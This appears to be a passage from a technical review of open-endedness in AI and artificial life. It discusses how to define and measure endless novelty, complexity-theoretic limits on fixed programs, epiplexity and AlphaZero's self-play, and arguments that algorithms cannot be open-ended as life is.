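The variant that succeeds uses Thompson sampling on a growing set of switches. It works in stages of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on. In each stage it considers only the first few switches, and their number is a small fixed fraction of the stage's length. The agent learns most of what matters about these switches before it takes on more. Its expected reward per round and its average bit-equivalent then grow in proportion to time. A matching proof shows that no agent can do better by more than a constant factor. The constants in the proof of linear growth allow at most about one switch for every 18,000 rounds of a stage, though a real agent could perhaps add switches faster.

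This shows that the definition can be met, and it suggests a principle of widening the target of learning gradually. But the definition covers only bandits, where actions do not affect later rounds, and the designer has to set the widening schedule by hand.

It is also doubtful that the insatiable bandit is what people mean by open-endedness. Each new switch is the same kind of thing as the last, so the agent's progress resembles counting, except that the agent earns more reward as it goes. In a second version, Zhu and Van Roy limit the expected reward to between 0 and 1, and the environment still qualifies as open-ended. The agent's average reward rises from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999, and each additional nine requires, on average, at least 6.6 more bits, so the information grows without limit while the reward hardly changes.

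### Is measurement the wrong goal?

Banzhaf and colleagues (2016) call a change "variation" if it gives new values to variables already in the observer's model, and they distinguish it from changes that force the observer to revise the model. The insatiable bandit produces only variation. The arrival of the first flying animals would have forced an observer to revise any model that described only swimming and walking.

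Stepney and Hickinbotham (2023) argue in *On the Open-Endedness of Detecting Open-Endedness* that trying to quantify open-endedness "misses the point". An open-ended system will eventually do something that the current model of its behaviour does not cover, and any measure that depends on that model will then be inadequate. They recommend that researchers study the mechanisms behind open-endedness instead.

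Their evidence comes from eight long runs of Stringmol, an artificial world of small programs somewhat like Tierra. A Stringmol program can be copied only by another program (Stepney, 2025, *Towards origins of virtual artificial life*). The runs were meant to test whether being spread out in space protects such programs from parasites. It did, and the arms race with the parasites also produced a range of other innovations. Stepney and Hickinbotham began with general measures, mainly one related to the activity statistics (Channon and colleagues, 2024 editorial). They then had to devise further measures for particular innovations after seeing them. They expect any open-ended system to need the same procedure.

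Hughes and colleagues disagree, arguing that it is both possible and important to quantify open-endedness. They reply mainly that the question becomes objective once somebody specifies the observer. An experiment can measure whether a given group of people can predict a system's artifacts, and whether they improve with practice. They also suggest that all reasonable observers might eventually agree. This would follow if good predictors all come to resemble Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that considers every program that could have produced the data and favours the shorter ones. But no computer can carry out that method exactly, so real observers could go on disagreeing for a long time.

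The main reply meets part of the objection. A prediction loss does not need a list of components drawn up in advance, and the observer's model can change as it learns. But somebody still has to decide what the observer predicts. If the loss covers only the colours of simulated creatures, it will not register the first creature that makes a sound. Requiring the observer to fix the loss in advance prevents cheating but makes this problem harder to avoid.

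More recent projects handle the choice in different ways. *Cultural Alien Sampler* (2025) describes an agent that invents ideas for paintings and compares each new idea with the most similar earlier one. The comparison uses embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a neural network represents a text or an image. The paper states that this moves the subjective part of the judgment into the choice of representation. *Seeking the Unfamiliar but Memorable* (2026) measures how far one particular learner's loss falls as it studies an artifact. The result therefore depends on that learner, whereas epiplexity, a related measure of learnable structure, involves a search over many possible learners.

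*TerraLingua* (2026) comes closest to accepting the objection while still measuring. In its simulated world, language-model agents have limited lifespans, compete for energy and leave behind written artifacts that later agents can read and modify. A separate language model, the "AI Anthropologist", reads the records without influencing events. It describes what it finds in words as well as numbers, so nobody has to list every kind of behaviour beforehand. It reported cooperative norms, division of labour and attempts at government. This observer is more flexible than a counter, but it learned its categories from human writing and may well report human institutions where there is only a faint likeness to them.

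The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Stepney and Hickinbotham measured their runs and object mainly to relying on a measure chosen beforehand. Hughes and colleagues claim objectivity only relative to a chosen observer. A fixed measure can show that novelty continues in the features it covers. If the measure falls to zero, the system may have stopped producing novelty, or it may have started producing a kind that the measure doesn't cover.

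### What a finite test can establish

Even if everyone agrees on an observer and a loss, no finite test can confirm that a process is open-ended. Sigaud and colleagues write that "we should wait forever" to find out whether an agent keeps taking on new goals.

A finite run can refute the learnability condition of Hughes and colleagues but cannot prove it, and it can neither prove nor refute their novelty condition. Learnability has to hold for every artifact and every pair of histories, so a single clear exception refutes it, such as a reader who does worse on chapter 10 after eight chapters than after three. Even after many successes, an exception may come later. Novelty requires that a harder artifact will always arrive. If none has arrived by the end of a run, one may still arrive later. In Tierra, for example, much longer programs took over only after a long period with little change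 in size.

In practice, even a refutation is only statistical, because the loss is an average over identical copies of the system. A tester can run a simulation many times but can observe only one history of life or of science.

To get around this difficulty, Sigaud and colleagues propose plotting how many new goals an agent has found over time and extrapolating the curve. If the curve levels off, the agent is not open-ended, while a curve that keeps rising, even logarithmically, counts in its favour. But slow growth and a distant ceiling can look much the same. Suppose an agent has found 10 goals after 10 hours and 20 after 100. A logarithmic curve through these points reaches 30 after 1,000 hours and keeps rising. Another simple curve through the same points never reaches 23. More data would show which of these two curves fits better, but another curve with a higher ceiling would then fit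 the longer run.

Another approach, which Sigaud and colleagues credit to Cartoni and Baldassarre, is to let an agent explore freely for a long time and then give it tasks it could not have anticipated. This shows how much useful knowledge the agent picked up and allows a fair comparison between agents that explored in different directions. Sigaud and colleagues point out that the method does not test open-endedness itself.

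A finite test can establish finite open-endedness, which means that, for a stated observer and loss, artifacts kept getting harder to predict from a fixed starting point, and more experience kept improving the observer's predictions, up to some horizon. Strictly, the test has to run a little past that horizon, because the last artifact has no later one to compare with. Such results are useful for comparing systems, even without knowing what they would do in the long run. For example, if one system plateaus after a day and another after a month, the second explores for longer.

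Claims about an infinite horizon need a proof from the system's rules. Zhu and Van Roy could give one for the insatiable bandit because its rules are simple enough to analyse completely. Researchers can also rule out a system without testing it if it can produce only finitely many artifacts. For more complicated systems there may be no general method. According to *Characterizing open-ended evolution through undecidability mechanisms in random Boolean networks*, earlier work proved that in one large class of systems with infinitely many possible states, open-ended evolution requires undecidability. A question is undecidable if no single algorithm answers it correctly in every case. Researchers could still prove that a particular system in this class is open-ended, but they should not expect one test to work for the whole class.

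## Can a fixed program keep producing something new?

Turing's learning machine has permanent rules, and so does any program that nobody edits while it runs. Such a program may run forever, but several mathematical results limit what it can produce. These results are all correct, but whether they apply to a real learning system depends on whether their assumptions hold, for example that nothing enters the system from outside or that its observers have unlimited computing time.

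### Repetition in a closed machine

Suppose w bits of memory record everything that affects what a machine does next. The machine has 2ʷ possible states, so it must return to an earlier state within 2ʷ steps. A machine with 3 bits, for example, must do so within 8 steps. If the machine is deterministic, each state has exactly one successor, and if it is closed, nothing outside it can change what happens. A machine that is both will repeat the same loop forever once it returns to an earlier state.

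The limit rises so fast with w that it rarely matters. A machine with 300 bits, enough to store about 37 letters of text, has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states. At a billion billion steps a second, it could run for about 6 × 10⁶⁴ years before it had to repeat a state. The universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old. Most machines loop sooner, because only something like a counter goes through every state. But even if each state's successor were chosen at random, the first repeat would come after about 2 × 10⁴⁵ steps on average, which would take roughly 4 billion times the age of the universe at the same speed.

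Recurrence does not explain Tierra's plateau, either. Tierra's programs stopped changing substantially within a few billion steps. Its memory held 60,000 instructions of 5 bits each, or 300,000 bits, so it had 2^300,000 possible states, far more than it could have visited in that time.

This result does not apply to a machine whose memory can grow, or to one that receives something from outside, such as data, user input or real randomness. A machine with w bits that receives such input still has only 2ʷ states, but it can go through them in an order that never repeats.

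### Rules that change

In *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms*, Adams, Zenil and colleagues (2016) tested what happens when a small machine is open in this way. They used elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, each cell's new value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule lists one output for each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Rule 30, for example, has the outputs 00011110, which is 30 in binary.

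One automaton, the "organism", could change its rule from step to step. Adams and colleagues counted a run as open-ended if it passed two tests. The organism's states or rules had to go on for more than 2ʷ steps without repeating, where w is its number of cells. Its sequence of states also had to be one that no single fixed rule could produce. They compared three ways of changing the rule:

- **Own state and environment.** A second automaton with a fixed rule serves as the environment. If a three-cell pattern makes up at least as large a share of the organism as of the environment, the organism's rule flips its output for that pattern. Flipping the output for 101, for example, turns rule 30 into rule 62.
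- **Environment only.** The environment has eight cells, and the organism uses them directly as its next rule.
- **Random changes.** Each of the rule's eight outputs flips with a probability of one half at every step.

The table gives the percentage of sampled runs that were open-ended. With a fixed rule, the figure is zero by definition.

| Cells in the organism | Own state and an equally wide environment | Own state and an environment 2.5 times as wide | Environment only | Random changes |
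|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.02 | 28.14 | 42.47 | 7.42 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 9.65 | 11.54 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 3.41 | 8.64 | 10.43 | 2.76 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 5.82 | 0.27 | 0.0052 |
| 7 | 1.06 | 5.34 | 0.7 | 0.00047 |

Copying the rule from the environment works best for the smallest organisms, but the advantage disappears for larger ones. An eight-cell environment with a fixed rule must repeat within 256 steps, and usually does so much sooner, after which it provides nothing new. Random changes do even worse, because those runs end with the whole row flickering between all zeros and all ones. When the rule depends on both the organism and its environment, the percentage of open-ended runs falls less steeply with organism size and rises as the environment gets wider. An environment half as wide as the organism produced no open-ended runs. Adams and colleagues conclude that making rules depend on a system's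 own state is the only one of these mechanisms that scales.

The experiment covers only organisms of three to seven cells, and its notion of novelty is weak. A three-cell organism has only eight states, so it can pass the test only by putting old states in a new order. A fixed procedure also decides how the rule changes, so the organism, its rule and its environment form a larger closed machine that must eventually repeat. With seven cells in each row and eight bits for the rule, that machine has 22 bits and repeats within about 4.2 million steps. The organism can exceed the limit set by its own number of states only by being open to a larger system, and Adams and colleagues accept that only part of a system can be open-ended by their definition.

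Later work makes it less clear which mechanism is best. Adams (2021), in *The Effects of Interaction Functions Between Two Cellular Automata*, let two three-cell automata change each other's rules. No runs were open-ended when the rules depended on both automata in a fixed way, but some were when the automaton to consult was chosen at random.

*Characterizing open-ended evolution through undecidability mechanisms in random Boolean networks* reports a score of zero for deterministic networks of 100 on-off nodes, and higher scores for versions with random elements. The zero is unavoidable because the score rewards moving from one repeating cycle to another, and a closed deterministic network never leaves the first cycle it enters. The ranking of the other versions depended on the kind of network. Random switching between two sets of rules scored highest in sparse networks whose nodes all updated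 together, but close to zero in networks with uneven connections whose nodes updated at random times.

### How little a long run adds

A machine with unlimited memory need not repeat itself, but another limit remains. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop can print them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the list of results can print them.

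Let S be the rule of a closed deterministic system, M₀ its starting state and Mₜ its state after t steps. One way to describe Mₜ is to write a program that contains S, M₀ and the number t, applies S to M₀ t times, and prints the result. The shortest program for Mₜ cannot be longer than this one, so

K(Mₜ) ≤ K(S) + K(M₀) + K(t) + c

where c is the length of the instructions that run the loop. The constant c does not depend on t, and neither do K(S) and K(M₀). Only the term for time can grow.

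The number of bits needed to specify a running time of t steps grows very slowly. It is about log₂ t, plus a few more to mark where the number ends, so doubling the running time adds about one bit. Specifying 10³⁰ steps takes about 100 bits, or about a dozen letters of text. A machine that takes a billion billion steps a second would need about 32,000 years to run that long. If its rule and starting state together take 1,000 bits to describe, its final state has a complexity of roughly 1,100 bits, even if storing that state takes a warehouse of hard drives.

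Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2018), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence*, prove that in a system that never repeats, the complexity of a state and the complexity of the time at which it appears differ by at most a constant. Given the time, a program can run the system to find the state, and given the state, it can run the system until that state appears and read off the time. Complexity rises without limit in such a system, but only because the complexity of the time does. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues suggest that the rise may be faster than it looks, because one second of the modelled process may stand for an exponential number of steps, but that does not help a computer that has to carry out every step.

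The bound holds only if the system receives no input. A system that reads a gigabyte of text may gain up to 8 billion bits. Random input also counts, and each coin flip can add a bit, but Kolmogorov complexity does not distinguish noise from useful information.

The bound does not prevent endless production either. A short program can print every string of zeros and ones in order: 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on. It eventually prints every book, every proof and every computer program. For any string it has printed, it will later print a more complex one, so it meets the simplest definition of open-ended evolution that Hernández-Orozco and colleagues consider. They regard it as a trivial case. The program does not select any strings, so the reader has to find a particular message in the list. A string's position number is about as long as the string itself, so anyone who knew a message's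 position would already have the message. Without that knowledge, a reader waiting for a particular 300-bit message must go through about 2³⁰⁰ strings.

### Structure that no program can pick out

The list of all strings also keeps returning to simple ones, such as the row of zeros that begins each new length. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues therefore define *strong* open-ended evolution, in which complexity keeps reaching new highs and never drops far in between. For this they need a measure that gives noise low complexity, so they use versions of two existing ones, sophistication and logical depth.

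Sophistication, which Moshe Koppel introduced, divides the description of an object into a program, which holds the structure, and its input, which holds the noise. The sophistication of x is the length of the shortest program p that outputs x from some input y, where the combined length of p and y exceeds K(x) by no more than a fixed allowance. A million coin flips have low sophistication because p can be "print the input". A million zeros do too, because p can be "print this many zeros". An object is sophisticated only if every near-shortest description of it needs a long program. The program must also stop on every input, because otherwise p could always be a short general-purpose interpreter and all the structure could go into y.

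Charles Bennett defined an object's logical depth as the time a near-shortest program needs to produce it. A list of coin flips is shallow because its shortest program essentially just prints the list, which is quick. A deep object has a short description, but producing the object from it takes a long computation. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues use a variant that measures this time against the busy beaver function, BB(j), which is the longest running time of any program of at most j bits that eventually stops. BB grows faster than any function a computer can calculate.

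Their theorem concerns a system in a changing environment. The system is adapted at a given moment if a short program can turn its state into a description of the environment. Suppose it is adapted at infinitely many times, δ₁, δ₂, δ₃ and so on. If the adapted states show strong open-ended evolution, then no algorithm can calculate these times. The proof supposes that an algorithm can, and derives a contradiction:

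1. Let D be a program that calculates δᵢ from i.
2. Combine D with the system's rule and starting state. This gives a program Q of fixed length that turns any i into the i-th adapted state.
3. Infinitely many values of i are incompressible, which means that no description of them is much shorter than the number itself. For these values, Q together with i is close to the shortest possible description of the adapted state.
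4. In that description, Q is the structure and i is the noise. Q always has the same length, so the state's sophistication cannot exceed a constant by more than a term of order log log i. This term is tiny: log₂ log₂ i is about 7 when i is 10³⁰.
5. Sophistication therefore falls back almost to a constant again and again. Strong open-ended evolution rules this out, so D cannot exist.

This result is the basis for the claim that open-ended evolution requires undecidability. The system itself may still be an ordinary program, but which of its states are adapted must be undecidable. The argument also applies to a program's complete output, because the list "step 1, step 2, step 3" is trivial to calculate. So by these measures, the complete output of a closed, fixed program can never be strongly open-ended. Only a selection from that output can be, and no program can make that selection.

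As an example of strong open-ended evolution, Hernández-Orozco and colleagues adapt a model by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. In Chaitin's model, the organism is a computer program that mutates at random. A mutant replaces its parent if it better approximates Chaitin's constant, Ω, the probability that a randomly chosen program eventually stops. The digits of Ω are enough to calculate busy beaver numbers. In the deterministic version, the next organism is whichever program within a certain number of mutations of the current one runs longest before stopping. If this brings no improvement, the search widens by one mutation. The organisms generate the busy beaver numbers in order, and the i-th number has a depth of i, so depth rises without limit and never falls.

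No computer can run this version, because finding the longest-running program requires knowing which programs stop, and Turing proved that no algorithm can decide this in every case. The example shows that the definition is consistent, but not that any real program meets it. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues grant that the model may seem unnatural, and compare it to the biosphere, where we can tell that an organism has failed once it goes extinct, but can't tell in advance that it will survive. A program that counts 1, 2, 3 and so on also passes every busy beaver number, so its output contains a strongly open-ended sequence, and the difficulty lies entirely in recognizing it.

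The theorem gives a necessary condition, not a sufficient one, and has little bearing on any run that could actually take place. On the busy beaver scale, 10³⁰ steps of computation correspond to at most about 100 bits of depth, because a program of roughly that length can count to 10³⁰ and then stop. The measures barely distinguish a minute's computation from a century's. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues conjecture that the result holds for every adequate measure of complexity, but they have not extended it to Bennett's original logical depth, which counts ordinary steps. They acknowledge that Bennett's algorithm for generating deep strings challenges their conjecture.

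### Where did AlphaZero's knowledge come from?

Information theory has a similar limit for facts about the world. The data processing inequality says that if Y depends on W only through X, then

I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; X)

where I is mutual information, as in the definition of the bit-equivalent. Suppose there are eight equally likely suspects, and a witness statement rules out four of them. The statement carries one bit about the culprit. Somebody may translate it, summarize it or write a commentary on it, but without new evidence none of these versions can carry more than one bit.

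Two recent papers apply this to language models that train on their own output. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026), a model generates its training data from its current parameters and random noise, so its new parameters cannot contain more information about the target skill than the old ones. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) reaches the same conclusion, and adds that finite samples and approximation errors usually make the model lose information. Both papers note that the limit no longer applies if the loop includes an independent signal, such as fresh human data or a separate verifier.

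AlphaZero looks like a counterexample. It learned to play chess better than any human through self-play, without any human games, starting from the rules and a learning algorithm, both of which are short. By the description-length bound, its final parameters have low Kolmogorov complexity, apart from whatever random numbers were used in training. Yet they take up megabytes and encode openings, tactics and the value of pieces in different positions. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) says it would clearly be wrong to conclude that AlphaZero learned little or nothing, although both standard theories of information seem to imply this.

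Part of the answer is that a model trained by self-play can generate all its own games and still receive an independent signal about which moves worked. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) point out in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* that the rules and the winning condition, which determine this signal, stay fixed whatever the player currently believes. This explains how AlphaZero could improve, but not how a few pages of rules could produce megabytes of data.

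A learner can also have information without having access to it. Zenil and colleagues illustrate this with a list of n entries, all zeros except for a single 1 in an unknown place. If n is 1,024, the complete list contains 10 bits of information about where the 1 is. A learner with time to check only half the entries has a 50% chance of finding the 1 and gaining all 10 bits. Otherwise it learns only that the 1 is in the other half, which gives it 1 bit, so on average it gains 5.5 bits. Checking more entries brings the average closer to 10 bits, although the list never changes. Similarly, the rules of chess determine the best move in every position, but finding it takes a huge amount of computing.

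Zenil and colleagues therefore distinguish two ways a learner can be open-ended. It can keep working out more consequences of what it already has, or it can keep collecting new evidence. The data processing inequality limits how much working out consequences can reveal about the outside world, but it does not determine how long a learner can continue before the consequences run out.

### Structure for an observer with limited time

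Finzi and colleagues turn this into a measure. Take some data X and an observer who can spend at most T steps of computing on it. The observer looks for a program P that assigns a probability to every possible version of the data within that time. The best program, P*, is the one that minimizes

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E is an average over the data that might occur. The second term is the number of bits needed to record the data with the program's help. An outcome to which the program gives a probability of 1/8 costs 3 bits, for example. The length of the best program is the data's epiplexity, and the second term, calculated for that program, is its time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity is the structure that the observer can learn, and time-bounded entropy is what still looks random afterwards.

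Coin flips have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because "every string is equally likely" is a short program and no other program does better. A strictly alternating string has little of either. Sophistication also separates structure from noise, but epiplexity adds a time limit. This makes a great difference in practice, because training a neural network gives an estimate of epiplexity, whereas it is impossible to prove that any particular string has a sophistication above a certain constant, often no more than a few thousand bits.

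The simplest estimate adds up the amounts by which the network's loss on each new example exceeds its final loss. If the losses are 8, 5, 3, 2 and 2 bits, the excess is 6 + 3 + 1 = 10 bits. Finzi and colleagues also use a stricter method, in which a second network learns from the first. The simple estimate is typically several times larger, but the two methods usually rank data sets in a similar order.

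A pseudorandom generator, a fixed program that stretches a random seed of k bits into a longer string of n bits, shows how computing can create information for a limited observer. If the generator is secure, no test that runs in a reasonable time can distinguish the string from coin flips with more than a negligible advantage. An observer with unlimited time could try every seed, so for that observer the string contains only k bits of information. Finzi and colleagues prove that for a limited observer, the string's time-bounded entropy is almost n bits. A deterministic generator that turns 256 bits into a million therefore produces nearly a million bits of apparent randomness. The proof relies on the existence of secure generators, which cryptographers assume but have not proved.

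This is new information of a useless kind, since the epiplexity stays close to a constant. Like the television that shows only noise, the generator surprises the observer and teaches it nothing. To see whether computing can also create structure, Finzi and colleagues returned to elementary cellular automata. They generated random rows of 64 cells, ran a rule on each row for 48 steps, and trained neural networks to predict the final row from the first. The three rules they compared are all eight bits long, but the results were very different:

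| Rule | Behaviour | Training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | periodic | quickly reaches the best possible predictions | low | low |
| 30 | chaotic | makes no progress | high | almost none |
| 54 | complex patterns | keeps improving slowly | medium | high |

Rule 54 is evidence that a tiny fixed program can give an observer with limited computing power a lot to learn. The observer can learn recurring patterns, such as "gliders" that travel along the row, and regularities in how they collide. Gliders are not part of the rule itself, and an observer needs them only because it lacks the computing power to work through all 48 steps.

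If the observer has enough computing power to run those steps, the structure disappears. Finzi and colleagues also compared networks that predict the final row directly with networks that can write out the rows in between. With little computing power, the direct networks do better, and their epiplexity at first rises with the computing budget, apparently because they learn more patterns. Above a certain budget, the networks that write out the intermediate rows suddenly do better, probably because they have learned the eight-bit rule and apply it repeatedly. Measured epiplexity then drops sharply, which means the observer predicts better with less knowledge.

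Chess fits the same pattern. A short program could play perfectly by following every line of play to the end of the game, but no physical computer could run it. A player with a realistic amount of computation has to learn openings, piece values and tactics instead, and AlphaZero stores this knowledge in its parameters.

Predicting data can also require a skill that the program generating it never uses. In a detective story, the author may choose the murderer first and plant the clues afterwards, while the reader has to work backwards from the clues. Finzi and colleagues built a simple version in which a program picks a random table of probabilities for which of eight symbols follows which, then uses it to generate a sequence of 512 symbols. A network sees the sequence and part of the table. To predict well, it has to estimate the missing part from the symbols so far, which the generating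 program never does. Epiplexity was highest when part of the table was missing, because the network then had to learn both to use the visible part and to infer the rest.

Finzi and colleagues think there is probably no general limit on how much larger the best predictor can be than the program that generated the data. If so, the description-length bound has no counterpart for limited observers. They have not proved this, but they do prove, again on a cryptographic assumption, that the epiplexity of some families of data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. Logarithmic growth has no limit, but it is as slow as the growth of K(t), and the proof does not show how to construct the data.

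### Why the observer has to grow

A computationally limited observer can find more structure in a program's output than an unlimited one, but the length of the output limits how much. For any n bits of data, epiplexity (the structure the observer can learn) and time-bounded entropy add up to at most n bits plus a constant, because the observer can always use a short program that treats the data as noise. An observer that reads a million bits can therefore learn at most about a million bits of structure, whatever program produced them.

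For ordinary data, the ceiling is usually much lower. Finzi and colleagues calculate it from scaling laws, which are formulas for how a network's loss falls as the network and its training data grow. With a fixed data set, extra computing power at first lets the network learn more structure, measured as epiplexity, but the amount then levels off. With typical values for language models, doubling the data raises the ceiling by only about 65%. While computing power is the limiting factor, doubling the epiplexity takes nearly 40 times as much computing power.

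Memory sets a further limit, as it does for the reader of Wikipedia. An observer with M bits of memory can hold at most M bits of structure at once. A deterministic system cannot stay open-ended forever to such an observer under the definition of Hughes and colleagues, which requires each additional artifact to improve the prediction of a given later one. The observer has only 2ᴹ memory states, so if the later artifact is far enough away, the observer must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat its earlier prediction instead of improving on it.

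However, an observer's budget can grow without any change to its program. The same training code can run on a network with a million parameters or a billion, and a fixed program can allocate more memory whenever it runs out. The cap on such a program comes from its hardware, running time and supply of data rather than the length of its code.

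## Is there a reason in principle why no algorithm can be open-ended?

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) argue in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* that no algorithm can be open-ended in the way that life is, even with unlimited memory and running time. They claim that living things discover new possibilities, whereas algorithms only rearrange the ones they start with. Their claim resembles Lovelace's objection, but they support it with an argument from biology that readers can check step by step.

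### New uses for old things

The argument begins with affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for what surroundings offer an animal, for good or ill. A step affords climbing, for example. What an object affords depends on the animal. People can drink from a coffee mug, rodents can hide behind it and insects can land on it (Renaudo, Zech and colleagues, 2022, *Computational models of affordance for robotics*).

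Roli and colleagues call the number of uses an object has indefinite, meaning that nobody can know it in advance, whether or not it is infinite. A screwdriver is made to turn screws, but it can also open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. An engine block can serve as a tractor chassis, a paperweight, a wine rack or a tool for cracking coconuts. One use also doesn't follow from another. Someone who knows that an engine block is heavy enough to hold down paper cannot deduce that its corners will break a coconut.

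Each new use can open up others. Once people crack coconuts on engine blocks, for instance, they have a reason to invent a clamp that holds the coconut still. The theoretical biologist Kauffman calls the possibilities one step away from the present state the "adjacent possible". *Beyond networks, towards adaptive systems* (2024) explains that this set keeps expanding because every step a system takes brings new steps within reach.

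The argument then runs as follows:

1. Organisms find new uses for things, and evolution builds on these discoveries.
2. Nobody can list the uses in advance or deduce them from the uses already known.
3. An algorithm works within a space fixed in advance. Its data structures, rules and permitted operations determine everything it can represent, so it can produce only new combinations.
4. Therefore no algorithm can do everything that organisms do, and none can be open-ended as evolution is.

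Roli and colleagues think this explains why artificial worlds such as Avida plateau. Avida's digital organisms can exploit a "new" food source only because the designers defined it as food. Because the plateaus also fit Standish's simpler explanation, that such worlds offer too little to adapt to, they don't show which explanation is right.

### Can a program have a future that nobody can list?

The first premise is clearly true of some animals. New Caledonian crows solve problems that take several improvised steps, and chimpanzees learn to use tools. Roli and colleagues infer that bacteria must have a little of this ability, because more complex behaviour evolved from theirs. But a lineage can also acquire a new use through random variation and selection, without any individual noticing an opportunity, and evolutionary algorithms work by variation and selection too.

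*Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit* (Palessandro, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of the second premise. The premise may mean that no list could include every candidate use, or that a complete list exists but nobody can tell which items on it will ever matter.

Palessandro illustrates the second meaning with a system whose state is an endless row of binary digits, g₀, g₁, g₂ and so on. An observer wants to predict only g₀. At each step a controller either picks a number n and copies gₙ into g₀, or picks nothing and sets g₀ to zero. The observer needs to know gₙ only if the controller is about to pick it. In one version the controller picks 1, 2, 3 and so on, so it is easy to tell when each digit will matter. In another, the controller runs every possible computer program, a few steps at a time, giving program n the number n as its input. When program n stops, the controller picks gₙ.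 The digit gₙ therefore matters only if program n eventually stops, and no algorithm can decide this for every n.

In this example the full list of candidates is known from the start, but no procedure can determine, for every candidate, whether it will ever be needed. Since the controller is an ordinary program, an algorithm can also have a future that nobody can state in advance, and this kind of openness does not distinguish organisms from algorithms. It requires an unbounded system, however. Palessandro points out that in a finite deterministic system, an exhaustive search could in principle determine which candidates will be needed, even if the search were infeasible in practice.

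The remaining meaning is that no list could contain every candidate. Palessandro proves something like this for an infinite system, because there are uncountably many ways of grouping its states and a list of finite descriptions can cover only countably many. But most of these groupings have no finite description and no apparent physical meaning. A short program can print the list of all finite texts, which includes a description of every use that a person can put into words. Roli and colleagues could fairly answer that such a list doesn't mark which texts describe uses that work. This is a serious difficulty for recognizing uses, but their third premise is about what a program can represent.

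### What is fixed in an algorithm?

A general-purpose programming language is fixed in advance, but it can express every procedure that any computer can carry out. For example, if a robot can crack a coconut on an engine block, some program in that language controls the necessary movements.

Roli and colleagues answer with a comparison to LEGO. A supply of bricks allows an enormous number of constructions, perhaps infinitely many, but all of them follow the rules for joining bricks. Someone who also has tape and a cutter can cut the bricks into any shape and join them anywhere, so nobody can list the parts or the rules. Roli and colleagues see this as the difference between human creativity and the novelty of algorithms, which comes from combining existing parts.

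The comparison shows that a poor choice of parts is limiting, but a finer-grained model could also represent cut bricks. The DNA of every known organism is built from the same four bases, so if recombining fixed parts ruled out true novelty, it would seem to rule it out for genomes too. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, would reply that a gene has no meaning apart from the cell that reads it. How a protein folds, for example, depends on conditions in the cell that the DNA sequence does not encode. But a program's effects also depend on the machine and surroundings in which it runs.

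Programmers also don't list the features that a neural network learns. *Creativity Reconsidered* (2026) points out that they usually don't know what kinds of creative products their systems will generate. Roli and colleagues accept that nobody writes these features down, but say they are still implicit in the set-up. A network can detect correlations only between variables that its designers' model of the data defines, and the designers choose the score that it maximizes. This is true, but an animal's senses also limit what it can register, and people have still worked out that atoms and radio waves exist. A fixed set of inputs therefore doesn't imply a fixed set of concepts.

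A system connected to the world also receives input that its programmers never saw. Jaeger counts this input as part of the "small world" an algorithm is confined to, because the input has to arrive in a prescribed format. But the format of a camera image doesn't determine what will appear in front of the camera.

Roli and colleagues discuss a robot whose goal is to open coconuts and whose only tool is an engine block that it uses as a paperweight. By moving at random, the robot may bump into the block and detect that it is hard and sharp. But it doesn't know that these properties will help it open coconuts, while a property like "moves to the left" will not. If the solution takes several such discoveries, and none of them brings a visible improvement, the robot must rely on luck.

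This describes a hard search problem well, but it does not show that a solution is impossible. How long a robot would need depends on what it has already learned about hard and brittle objects. Roboticists have started on simple cases. *Building an Affordances Map With Interactive Perception* describes robots that explore their surroundings and build their own representations of what objects allow them to do.

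### Self-maintenance and goals of one's own

The argument about uses depends on one about goals, because an object has a use only for someone who wants something. Roli and colleagues hold that algorithms cannot want anything. Jaeger bases this claim on autopoiesis, the ability of living things to make and maintain themselves. A cell's metabolism produces the proteins and fats that form the membrane and its transport channels, and the membrane maintains the internal conditions that metabolism needs. If the cycle stops, the cell dies. Staying alive is therefore a goal that comes from the cell's own organization, and it makes some things good for the cell and others bad.

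An algorithm, by contrast, gets its goals, data and computing environment from people. It spends no effort on continuing to exist, and its owner can store, delete and reload it without affecting how well it works. Jaeger concludes that AI imitates intelligent behaviour without being an agent, and proposes renaming the field "algorithmic mimicry". He thinks only organisms have to decide what is relevant, because an algorithm's designers have already made its problems well-defined. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) adds that real motivation can come only from a precarious existence.

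Jaeger grants that a computer can simulate self-maintenance. John von Neumann designed a self-reproducing cellular automaton, and in some later models the program can rewrite its own rules. But Jaeger argues that a simulated cell isn't alive, because it doesn't build the hardware it runs on. That may be right, but it matters less for open-endedness than for life, because some of what a simulation produces is real. A proof produced by a simulated mathematician, for example, is a real proof. If open-endedness depends only on novelty and learnability, as Hughes and colleagues propose, then the origin of a system's goals doesn't affect whether it is open-ended.

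Goals could still matter as a cause if only a system that can die would keep exploring. Tierra is weak evidence against a simple version of this idea, since its programs could die and evolution there still reached a plateau. Jaeger could reply that Tierra's programs never built or repaired their own machinery. But an organism hardly chooses its basic goal either, since natural selection favoured ancestors that tried to survive. Organisms do set themselves endless subordinate goals, such as finding a sharp edge, but the argument doesn't show that a program with a fixed main objective could not do the same.

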